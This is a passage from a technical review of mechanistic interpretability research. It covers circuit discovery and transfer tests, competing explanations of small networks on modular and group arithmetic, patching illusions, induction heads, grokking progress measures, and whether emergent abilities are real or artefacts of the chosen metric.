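In GPT-2 Small, both groups use head 9.9, one of the three Name Movers, but the signals that direct its attention differ markedly. In a typical BABA prompt, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses that mark to direct its attention. In an ABBA prompt the answer is the first item, so the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. Franco and colleagues got these descriptions by prompting a language model with examples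 of text where each signal was strong. About 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a description that fitted better than chance, and the researchers call the interpretations suggestive.

In Rai and colleagues' tests of the same model, the ABBA circuit scored 0.52 on BABA prompts, where the BABA circuit scored 0.85. The BABA circuit scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, almost as much as the ABBA circuit's 0.59. Transfer failed in only one direction, which looks like weak evidence of a switch. But an edge in these circuits carries everything that one component sends to another. If two mechanisms use the same edge for different signals, a circuit that keeps the edge keeps both signals, and it will pass a transfer test even though the model uses a different mechanism for each kind of prompt. Comparing edges, which wrongly suggested a switch in the copying task, may therefore miss one here.

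Franco and colleagues found something similar across languages. When they gave IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese to a multilingual model, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The model used many of the same components for all four, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language.

### Grouping examples before the search

If averaging causes the problem, one remedy is to sort the examples first. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery, and their version of it, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

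1. Compute the attribution score of every edge on each example, without averaging. This gives each example a list of about ten thousand to a million numbers, depending on the model.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 percent of the total score, and ignore the rest.
3. Compress each list of marks to 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar examples.
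4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.
5. Test every circuit on new examples of every kind, and compare the results with those from random groups of the same sizes.

The last step is essential because clustering algorithms return groups even when the data contain none. On mixtures of different tasks, every group in all three models contained examples of only one task, although the algorithm had no access to the labels. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for IOI groups worked on IOI but failed on sequences, and the circuits for sequence groups did the opposite. Circuits from random groups worked moderately well on all the tasks.

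Within a single task, the results were mixed. For the seven pairs of variants where transfer had failed in both directions, the method sorted the two variants into different groups with few errors. The circuits for these groups showed a clear division in four of the seven pairs and a weaker division in one more, while random groups showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The method also separated ABBA from BABA prompts fairly well in GPT-2 Small, in agreement with Franco and colleagues, but not in the two larger models.

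On an entity binding task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method put the first and last boxes in separate groups of their own and scattered the six in between. This is some further evidence on switching and drift, since it fits a model that treats the two ends of a list specially and changes mechanism gradually in the middle.

Rai and colleagues stress that the groups are hypotheses about mechanisms that still have to be tested, partly because the method depends on accurate attribution scores and can't yet determine how many mechanisms there are. When the researchers used a statistical rule to set the number of groups within a task, they typically got ten, though they had written only two or three variants. They therefore set the number by hand, but someone studying a new task would not know what number to use.

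Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, met the same difficulty with addition. Sun divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, scored every edge of Gemma-2-2B on each type, and linked two types if their edge rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6. This gave about five families, including one for operands of equal length, one for a longer first number and one for a longer second number. A threshold of 0.4 gave only one family, and a threshold close to 1 left each of the 64 types on its own. Some of the divisions may well be real, because the model's accuracy sometimes changes by more than 20 percent when the longer number moves from first place to second. But Makou and colleagues point out that Sun did not test whether the differences in structure affect function, and without a transfer test we can't know whether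 the model has five ways of adding or one.

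## Right components, wrong explanation

A researcher who has found the right components still has to work out what they compute. Patching and ablation can show that a head matters for the answer but not which algorithm it is part of, and different algorithms can use the same components and produce similar measurements. In the clearest cases, researchers disagreed about what networks were doing even though the networks were small enough to inspect every weight and try every possible input.

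### Three accounts of the same task

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles, a and b, and must output the single shuffle, ab, that has the same effect as doing both. The main version has one hidden layer of *neurons*. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, a function called ReLU.

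The algorithm they proposed relies on a *representation*, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each shuffle a, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and add up the diagonal of the result (its *trace*).

If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes ab exactly. The result is then the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

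The experiments showed that the neurons contained information about ρ(ab) and that the network needed it. Two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's output scores and nearly all the variance in its input weights. With a change of coordinates, the researchers recovered ρ(ab) from the neurons' activations almost exactly. When they removed the directions that carry the more important of the two matrices, the loss (a measure of error) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. But they had worked out how the neurons do the multiplication only for one-by-one matrices.

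Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that each shuffle's contribution to a neuron took only a handful of values. Consider a neuron that tests whether the two shuffles together move a card from place 5 to place 1. The card stops at some place in between, and each shuffle contributes a number that depends on that place:

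| Place in between | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shuffle moves the card from place 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The other moves a card from here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If one shuffle moves the card to place 2 and the other moves a card from place 2 to place 1, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. Any mismatch gives a nonzero total. Shuffles that share a value form a *coset*. 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify the answer.

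In 228 networks trained on shuffles of five or six cards, more than 99 percent of the neurons followed cosets to some degree, most of them almost perfectly. When Stander and colleagues reversed the sign of one shuffle's contribution, accuracy fell to zero, but when they reversed both, it stayed at 100 percent. ReLU loses information by turning every negative total into zero, so they replaced it with the absolute value. The loss then fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

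They also had another explanation for the earlier evidence. The number of cosets a candidate shares with the right answer correlates with the trace, so the output scores would follow the traces even if the network never multiplied two matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, concluded that both teams had described real properties of single neurons but not how the neurons work together. In their account, each representation has a small set of vectors that it rearranges among themselves. The most important case has five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and shuffling the cards shuffles the vectors in the same way. Each neuron handles one ordered pair of vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. This explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one four-dimensional representation much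 more often than another. The rarer one needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

To check an explanation, Wu and colleagues tried to turn it into a guarantee of the network's accuracy:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much it prefers the right answer to any other.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
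4. Count the inputs for which the preference is larger than the possible difference. The real network must get these right.

Trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would give a network's exact accuracy without any explanation, so a good explanation should also make the calculation faster. In 100 networks, the coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above zero. The new account guaranteed close to 100 percent for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. The calculation took about a third as long as trying every pair.

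Of the 100 networks, 45 did not fit the new account, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Yet all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had the properties that the two earlier teams had described, so those properties can't show which networks somebody understands. Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but it gained little support by passing them. A failed guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation either, since the researcher may have been too pessimistic when translating the explanation into a calculation. The dispute has so far produced a well-supported account of about half the networks.

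### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that similar networks can learn different algorithms from the same data. Their task was addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1, but with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks placed the numbers around a circle. From there, the researchers described two ways to add:

- The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers.
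- The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9. Both pairs add up to 6, and both midpoints fall on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum.

The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums differ. This weakness appears in the formulas for the score of a candidate answer c:

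Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as a and b move towards opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they fixed to treat both inputs equally. With fixed attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between a and b. When they isolated a single circle in this network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula 75 percent. In the standard transformer, the score depended much less on distance. The researchers then trained networks with settings in between and found a boundary where their measures changed from Pizza values to Clock values. Networks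 on both sides had perfect accuracy, so this looked like an internal transition that was invisible in their behaviour.

Two later studies with several authors in common dispute that reading. For *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues' release and examined the inputs to the hidden neurons. If the standard transformer had added the angles by that stage, the inputs should form a ring. In both networks they formed the flat disc that the Pizza algorithm produces. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the neurons in the two designs also responded most strongly to nearly the same pairs of numbers. The researchers concluded that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in these networks.

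*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats Clock and Pizza as two implementations of one procedure. In this procedure, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of similar numbers, and several groups together identify it. The paper argues that the coset circuits for shuffles fit the same pattern.

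The studies measured different things. Zhong and colleagues looked mainly at output scores and gradients, and the differences they found still need an explanation. But if the hidden neurons work in nearly the same way on both sides of the boundary, the claim that the network switched algorithms is too strong, and the switch probably didn't happen. Anyone who reports a change of algorithm should therefore specify how different two computations must be to count as two algorithms.

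### The IOI circuit on new prompts

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on prompts that repeat both names, but they did not measure their circuit's performance on them. Their rule of dropping the repeated name gives no answer for these prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) measured the circuit's performance in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using prompts that add "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. They also tested a second variant that mentions Mary a third time. If the circuit drops the most repeated name, it should answer "John" on the second variant.

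GPT-2 Small still preferred "Mary", by about eight to one in the first variant and three to one in the second. The average logit differences were:

| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit seems to handle the new prompts better than the model does because of how researchers score circuits. In the original prompts only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes the paths to the repetition-detecting heads from the second "John" but not from "Mary". To score the circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with averages, which removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated in the new prompts. This replacement leaves "John" as the only name to suppress, which in effect supplies the answer.

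Nainani and colleagues then restored the paths from the later mentions of "Mary", 10 edges for the first variant and 20 for the second. With three mentions of Mary, this cut the gap between circuit and model from 1.95 to 0.25. With two, the gap shrank only from 0.60 to 0.50, and the circuit went from scoring above the model to scoring below it. When they repeated the path patching on the new prompts, the same heads mattered and no new ones stood out. This is good evidence that Wang and colleagues had found the right heads, though the new circuits still score more than a fifth below the model.

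The description of what the heads do is less secure. "Drop the repeated name" summarises their combined effect when there is only one repeated name. When there are two, the heads receive signals about both, and something else must favour "Mary". Two of the S-Inhibition heads still attend mainly to the second "John". One Previous Token head favours whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary", but the researchers left the full mechanism to future work. A rule that suppresses the most recent name would also give the right answer on all three kinds of prompt, but it can't fully explain the model's behaviour, since the model's preference weakens each time "Mary" is repeated.

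Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends stating which inputs and interventions a score covers and giving confidence bounds for it. The original circuit's logit difference is 0.90 times the model's on the old prompts and 2.59 times the model's on prompts with three mentions of "Mary". Stating the inputs would warn readers not to apply the 0.90 score to other prompts. Tight bounds would show that the score is precise, but they wouldn't show that the rule is correct.

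### Interpretability illusions

Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that this method can give conflicting answers for the same neuron in different datasets. For example, the texts that activate a neuron most might all be dates in an encyclopedia but all insults in a set of film reviews. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have a convincing label and no sign that it was incomplete. The usual explanation for these conflicts is that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

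*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described an illusion that can arise even when the researcher intervenes on the model. Many researchers now patch a single direction in a component's activation, instead of the whole activation, to try to isolate one concept. To see how this can mislead, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later part of the model uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. Patching either coordinate alone has no effect.

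Now patch from A into B along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The patch replaces only the part of B's activation that lies along v:

patched = B + (v·A − v·B) v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the model's answer changes. The patch has used a difference between the prompts that has no effect on the model's output to activate a pathway that was dormant in both runs. This makes v wrongly appear to carry the concept that distinguishes the prompts.

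Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), an algorithm that looks for directions that change the output when patched. DAS found a direction that seemed to encode the position of the names in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the IOI circuit. It also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests, so DAS does not always give misleading results.

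Makelov and colleagues consider it possible, but unlikely as a general explanation, that the model really does store the concept in both coordinates, with effects that normally cancel out. Their analysis suggests that such directions exist in almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate, and it would be odd for the model to store and cancel the same information in all of them.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) replied in defence of DAS. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) summarises one of their arguments, that an explanation found by DAS still lets researchers predict and control the model's output. That is a fair defence if prediction or control is the aim. In the example above, patching along v does change the answer reliably. But this doesn't answer the objection that the model may not use v when nobody intervenes. Méloux and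 colleagues consider the debate resolved once each side states its aim. Stating aims does remove some of the disagreement, but a researcher who says "this is how the model does it" is making a claim about the unpatched model, and successful control is not enough to support it.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux and colleagues asked how many explanations of one network can pass the field's tests. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if only one value is consistent with the data. The researchers applied this idea to explanations, using networks small enough to check every candidate.

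Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. At least two simple programs do this. One checks that A or B is 1, but not both. The other checks for A without B, or B without A.

The researchers first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then assigned logical operations to the neurons in every way that fitted the activations, which gave 45,543 interpretations, an average of 536 per circuit. They also started with the two programs and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing a step in the program always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. Both programs had perfect matches, 159 in total.

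As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but it stopped falling after about four tasks.

The totals exaggerate the problem somewhat. Two circuits can be counted separately even if they differ only by a connection that does nothing, and the circuit test did not require that removing a circuit break the network. XOR also has only four basic inputs, which leaves few ways to tell explanations apart. Language models allow far more varied tests, though they also have far more components. The more worrying result is that two different programs both scored perfectly on a demanding causal test. A researcher who had thought of only one of them would have had good reason to stop looking for another.

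Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. The pragmatic one is to accept any explanation that serves its purpose, such as predicting errors or changing behaviour, whether or not it is the only one. The strict one is to add requirements so that fewer explanations pass. For example, an explanation might have to account for every part of the network, with causal evidence for whatever it leaves out, or pass several independent kinds of test. In their networks, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. They also doubt that a unique explanation is always possible, since physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions.

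The pragmatic response is reasonable for correcting a model's mistakes, but it is not enough to show that a mechanism has changed. Suppose a researcher explains an early checkpoint with one XOR program and a later checkpoint with the other. If both programs fit both checkpoints, the reported change may be only in the researcher's choice of explanation. To find out, the researcher would have to test both programs at both checkpoints and see whether either one stops fitting.

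## Training transitions seen through measures chosen by researchers

Researchers studying how a model changes during training usually start by choosing a skill, or a circuit they have already found in the finished model, and building a score for it. They compute the score at earlier checkpoints and look for a jump. If something inside the model changes over the same period, they propose that change as the cause. This procedure has produced some of the best-known results about how language models learn. But a badly chosen score can create a jump, and even a good one misses changes it was not built to measure.

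### The in-context learning score

*In-context learning* is a model's use of the earlier text in a prompt to predict what comes later. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied when 34 transformers acquired it. They used a simple score, averaged over many texts:

score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

The loss at a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that benefits from the extra 450 tokens of context has a lower loss at token 500 than at token 50, so its score is negative. Subtracting the loss at token 50 removes much of the effect of abilities that don't depend on context, such as knowing which words are common.

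In models with more than one layer, the gap between the losses at positions 50 and 500 was under 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. It grew to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. At that gap, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The overall loss curve, which otherwise flattens steadily, had a visible bump over the same period.

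Induction heads also formed in this window. The researchers detected them by giving each model a repeating sequence of random tokens and measuring how strongly each head attended to the token that induction would predict. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-step induction circuit, never formed such heads and never gained much in-context learning.

Two things happening together is weak evidence that one causes the other, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. In the modified models, each head could mix the key at position j with the key at the position before it, which does the work of a Previous Token head:

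new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. A single layer can now perform induction. If induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, one-layer models should now show that improvement and deeper models should show it earlier in training, and both happened. In small models without MLP blocks, ablating the induction heads also removed almost all in-context learning.

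The errors changed as this explanation predicts. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on them and had only about 15 checkpoints for each. They also suggested another explanation, that models learn a general ability to combine heads across layers at this point in training, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together.

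The mechanism may also keep changing after the jump while the score stays flat. Suppose the loss at token 50 falls from 3.0 to 2.5 while the loss at token 500 falls from 2.6 to 2.1. The score remains −0.4, but the model now predicts better at both positions and may be using its context in a new way.

### Why the change is sudden

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small two-layer transformers on a task that requires in-context learning. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with labels and then one of the characters again, and the model had to give its label. The labels were random in every prompt, so memorising them did not help. The main model guessed between the two labels for a long time, at 50 percent accuracy, and then improved rapidly to 99.99 percent.

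All eight heads in the model's second layer developed some induction behaviour, and their contributions added up. The strongest head alone reached about 98 percent accuracy, and so did the other seven together. Barez and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a sharp transition can arise from the combined effect of many gradually developing heads. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the loss still dropped suddenly after a plateau when Singh and colleagues trained models with only one active head in the second layer.

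The researchers found a better explanation inside the circuit, which has three parts: one records the previous token at each position, one finds the match, and one copies the label to the output. They fixed some of these parts in their finished form from the start of training, a method they call *clamping*, and let the model learn the rest. The loss fell smoothly, with no plateau, when only copying remained to be learned, and almost smoothly when only matching remained. When two parts remained, the plateau and the sudden drop came back.

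A one-number version of their toy model shows why. Let the quality of the three parts be a, b and c, and suppose training pushes the product abc towards 1 by reducing the squared error ½(1 − abc)². The push on a is then

(1 − abc) × bc

If all three are at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If b and c are already at 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as strong. Each part therefore improves very slowly until the others are good enough to make it useful, and then all three speed each other up. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern using a simplified task and transformer. They found that only three dimensions of the model's parameters accounted for the emergence of an induction head, and that the time the head took to emerge grew with the square of the context length.

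The jump in Singh and colleagues' models is a real change in behaviour, but no single component switched on to cause it. A researcher looking for a component that changed as abruptly as the score may find none, or may pick the one whose own score happens to rise fastest.

### A different score favours different heads

People more often use "in-context learning" to mean *few-shot learning*, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether induction heads are responsible for this too. They compared them with *function vector heads*, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To find these, they proceeded as follows:

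1. Average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate one task with ten examples.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that a prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Insert the averaged output into the model as it reads a shuffled prompt, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2 percent of heads by function vector score were mostly different from the top 2 percent by induction score. But the two scores were correlated. The best function vector heads typically ranked above 90 to 95 percent of all heads on induction, and vice versa. Ablating the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove some function vector heads.

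Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations with the overlap excluded. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still reduced it substantially. On Olsson and colleagues' score, the order was reversed in all but the smaller models, though the difference shrank with size. So the original finding largely holds for that score but doesn't extend to few-shot learning in larger models.

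The two kinds of head also develop at different times. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens, and strengthened gradually until the end of training. If the in-context learning score levels off as early in Pythia as it did in Olsson and colleagues' models, a researcher relying on that score would miss the rise of function vector heads, which matter most for few-shot learning.

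Many function vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. None of the heads that ended up as induction heads had made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Another possibility is that the function vector heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention is more divided. But heads with little induction behaviour were also important for few-shot learning, which is evidence against this second explanation. Eight checkpoints per model are too few to show exactly how any one head changed.

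### Grokking and progress measures

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the clearest example of a mechanism that grows before behaviour changes. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around as on a clock with 113 numbers, using 30 percent of all possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*.

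The finished network represented numbers as waves, and only five frequencies mattered for its answers. The researchers used these to define two *progress measures*, scores that track a mechanism as it forms. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when its output keeps only the parts of the five frequencies that depend on the sum. *Excluded loss* is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. Removing them should barely affect a network that relies on memorised answers, so its excluded loss should be low.

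| Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls | The network memorises |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises | The circuit forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Memorised answers disappear |

In the middle phase, the network keeps answering the training pairs correctly but changes how it produces the answers. A researcher tracking only accuracy would place the change at around epoch 10,000, thousands of epochs after the circuit began to form. Weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, probably drives the change. The circuit can produce the correct answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs, and the networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

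Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds angles, which later work on the Clock and Pizza algorithms disputes. The timeline probably holds even if that conclusion is wrong, because the two measures depend mainly on which frequencies the network uses and much less on how its neurons combine them.

However, the researchers could define these measures only after reverse-engineering the finished network, and could not predict when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. They also caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings about grokking carry over to large language models, which train on far more data and see most of it far fewer times.

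### Jumps that come from the metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. It reported many abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that many of these jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric.

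Their argument applies equally to checkpoints, as in the earlier example of ten-digit answers. For any ten-token answer with independent errors, the probability of an exact match is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.86 | 8.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.92 | 9.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 0.82 |

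Accuracy per token rises in equal steps, but the last step, from 0.92 to 0.98, adds more than three times as much to the exact-match score as the first. Nothing special happens in the model during that step. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that Schaeffer and colleagues found gradual improvement in addition with model size when they used a metric that gives credit for partly correct answers.

A smooth curve isn't necessarily more accurate, though. One metric in the debate is token edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this metric on a word-unscrambling task and found that it barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and correlated poorly with exact match. Such a metric may improve smoothly because answers that look more like the right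 one score better, even if the model still can't do the task.

Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice exams with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, a measure of error in the predicted probabilities. Performance still began to rise sharply only after the training loss fell below a threshold. The Brier score also improved before that point, but was no better than guessing. This is good evidence that scoring answers as right or wrong did not create the jump. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since a model might improve suddenly because it has learned to handle multiple-choice questions.

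*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that training runs on addition fell into two groups, those that succeeded and those that failed, with few in between. To check for a threshold effect, the study replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, and still found two groups. This measure also requires every token to be right, but it changes continuously as the model does.

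Losses on individual tokens provide further evidence, because they don't depend on a threshold. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Chang and colleagues (2024), who followed a million tokens of unseen text through five training runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly, at similar points in each run. Different tokens jump at different times, so their average loss can look smooth, and a smooth average is therefore weak evidence against abrupt change. POLCA makes use of these differences by grouping examples according to how their losses change. The jump in Olsson and colleagues' score is also hard to explain as a threshold effect, since the score is a difference between two continuous losses, and they got similar results with other token positions.

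Averaging can also cause the opposite error: *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that pooling easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold. Suppose that over four checkpoints, accuracy on the easy questions is 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, while accuracy on the hard ones is 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. The average stays at 0.5 for three checkpoints and then jumps to 0.7, although the model was changing all along. The text recommends scoring easy and hard questions separately, using a continuous metric, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal measures that change before the jump.

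Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is probably right for some reported jumps, but not all. A jump that passes these checks is a real change in behaviour, but the model may have changed its mechanism or only become better at using the one it had.

### Components that change while behaviour stays the same

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost that role near the end of training, just as head 11.0 took on more of it. The model's performance on the tasks that use these heads hardly changed.

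A researcher who tracked only accuracy would miss the turnover. Tracking only head 4.6 would instead lead a researcher to report that the model had lost its name-moving mechanism, and this would be a false transition if other heads had taken over its function.

Tigges and colleagues argue that the algorithm stayed the same throughout training. They worked out the IOI circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps, each carried out by certain types of head. For each step, they ablated the heads of the expected type and divided the resulting damage by the damage from ablating every head that could have contributed. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the ratios were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the final step. The ratios did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

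This is good evidence that the final algorithm was in use from early on, but weaker evidence that no other algorithm was. With a ratio of 60 percent, another mechanism could also have contributed, and it could have changed while the ratio stayed steady. The researchers also started measuring only when every type of head in the final circuit was present, so the comparison leaves out any earlier algorithm that used different types.

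### Skills and mechanisms that come and go

A score can rise and fall between two checkpoints, and researchers who look at only a few will miss it. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found large swings of this kind in recent open models. In one test, the prompt contains sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the list answers 4, and one that does the arithmetic answers 8. The accuracy of OLMo3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, was:

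| Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion | 81% |
| 2.19 trillion | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion | 81.7% |

A researcher with only the first and last of these checkpoints would conclude that the skill was stable. So would one who used ordinary benchmarks, because the model's scores on them hardly changed. The test detects the change because the two strategies give different answers. If the next answer in the list had also been the right one, the model would have scored well with either strategy.

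Wen and colleagues considered whether the swings were artefacts. The swings appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers as well as in accuracy, so scoring each answer as simply right or wrong did not cause them. One more training step barely changed the results, which is evidence against random jitter from one update to the next. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

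The researchers propose that general circuits compete with shallow ones for limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which prevails. But their tests measure behaviour, and they did not trace the circuits at the checkpoints where accuracy collapsed. The arithmetic circuit might have broken down, or it might have been intact while a list-continuing circuit overrode it.

A network's entire strategy for a task can also be temporary. Barez and colleagues describe synthetic experiments by Singh and colleagues (2023) in which networks first learned to use the examples in the prompt and later relied on associations stored in their weights. The loss kept falling during the change. A researcher who examined only the final network would have no reason to build a score for the earlier strategy.

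Any score derived from a finished circuit can miss changes between earlier mechanisms. Suppose a model solves a task with mechanism A early in training, then with B, and finally with C, getting every answer right throughout. A score based on C would be 0, 0 and 1 at these three stages. These values show when C appears, but not that the model switched from A to B. If B shares some components with C, the score may instead be 0, 0.5 and 1, and a researcher could easily mistake B for a half-built version of C.

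The same could happen with the grokking measures. If a network had temporarily added numbers using a sixth frequency, restricted loss would not have detected it. Excluded loss removes only the five frequencies used by the final network, so it would have stayed low, and the researchers would have mistaken the temporary circuit for memorisation.

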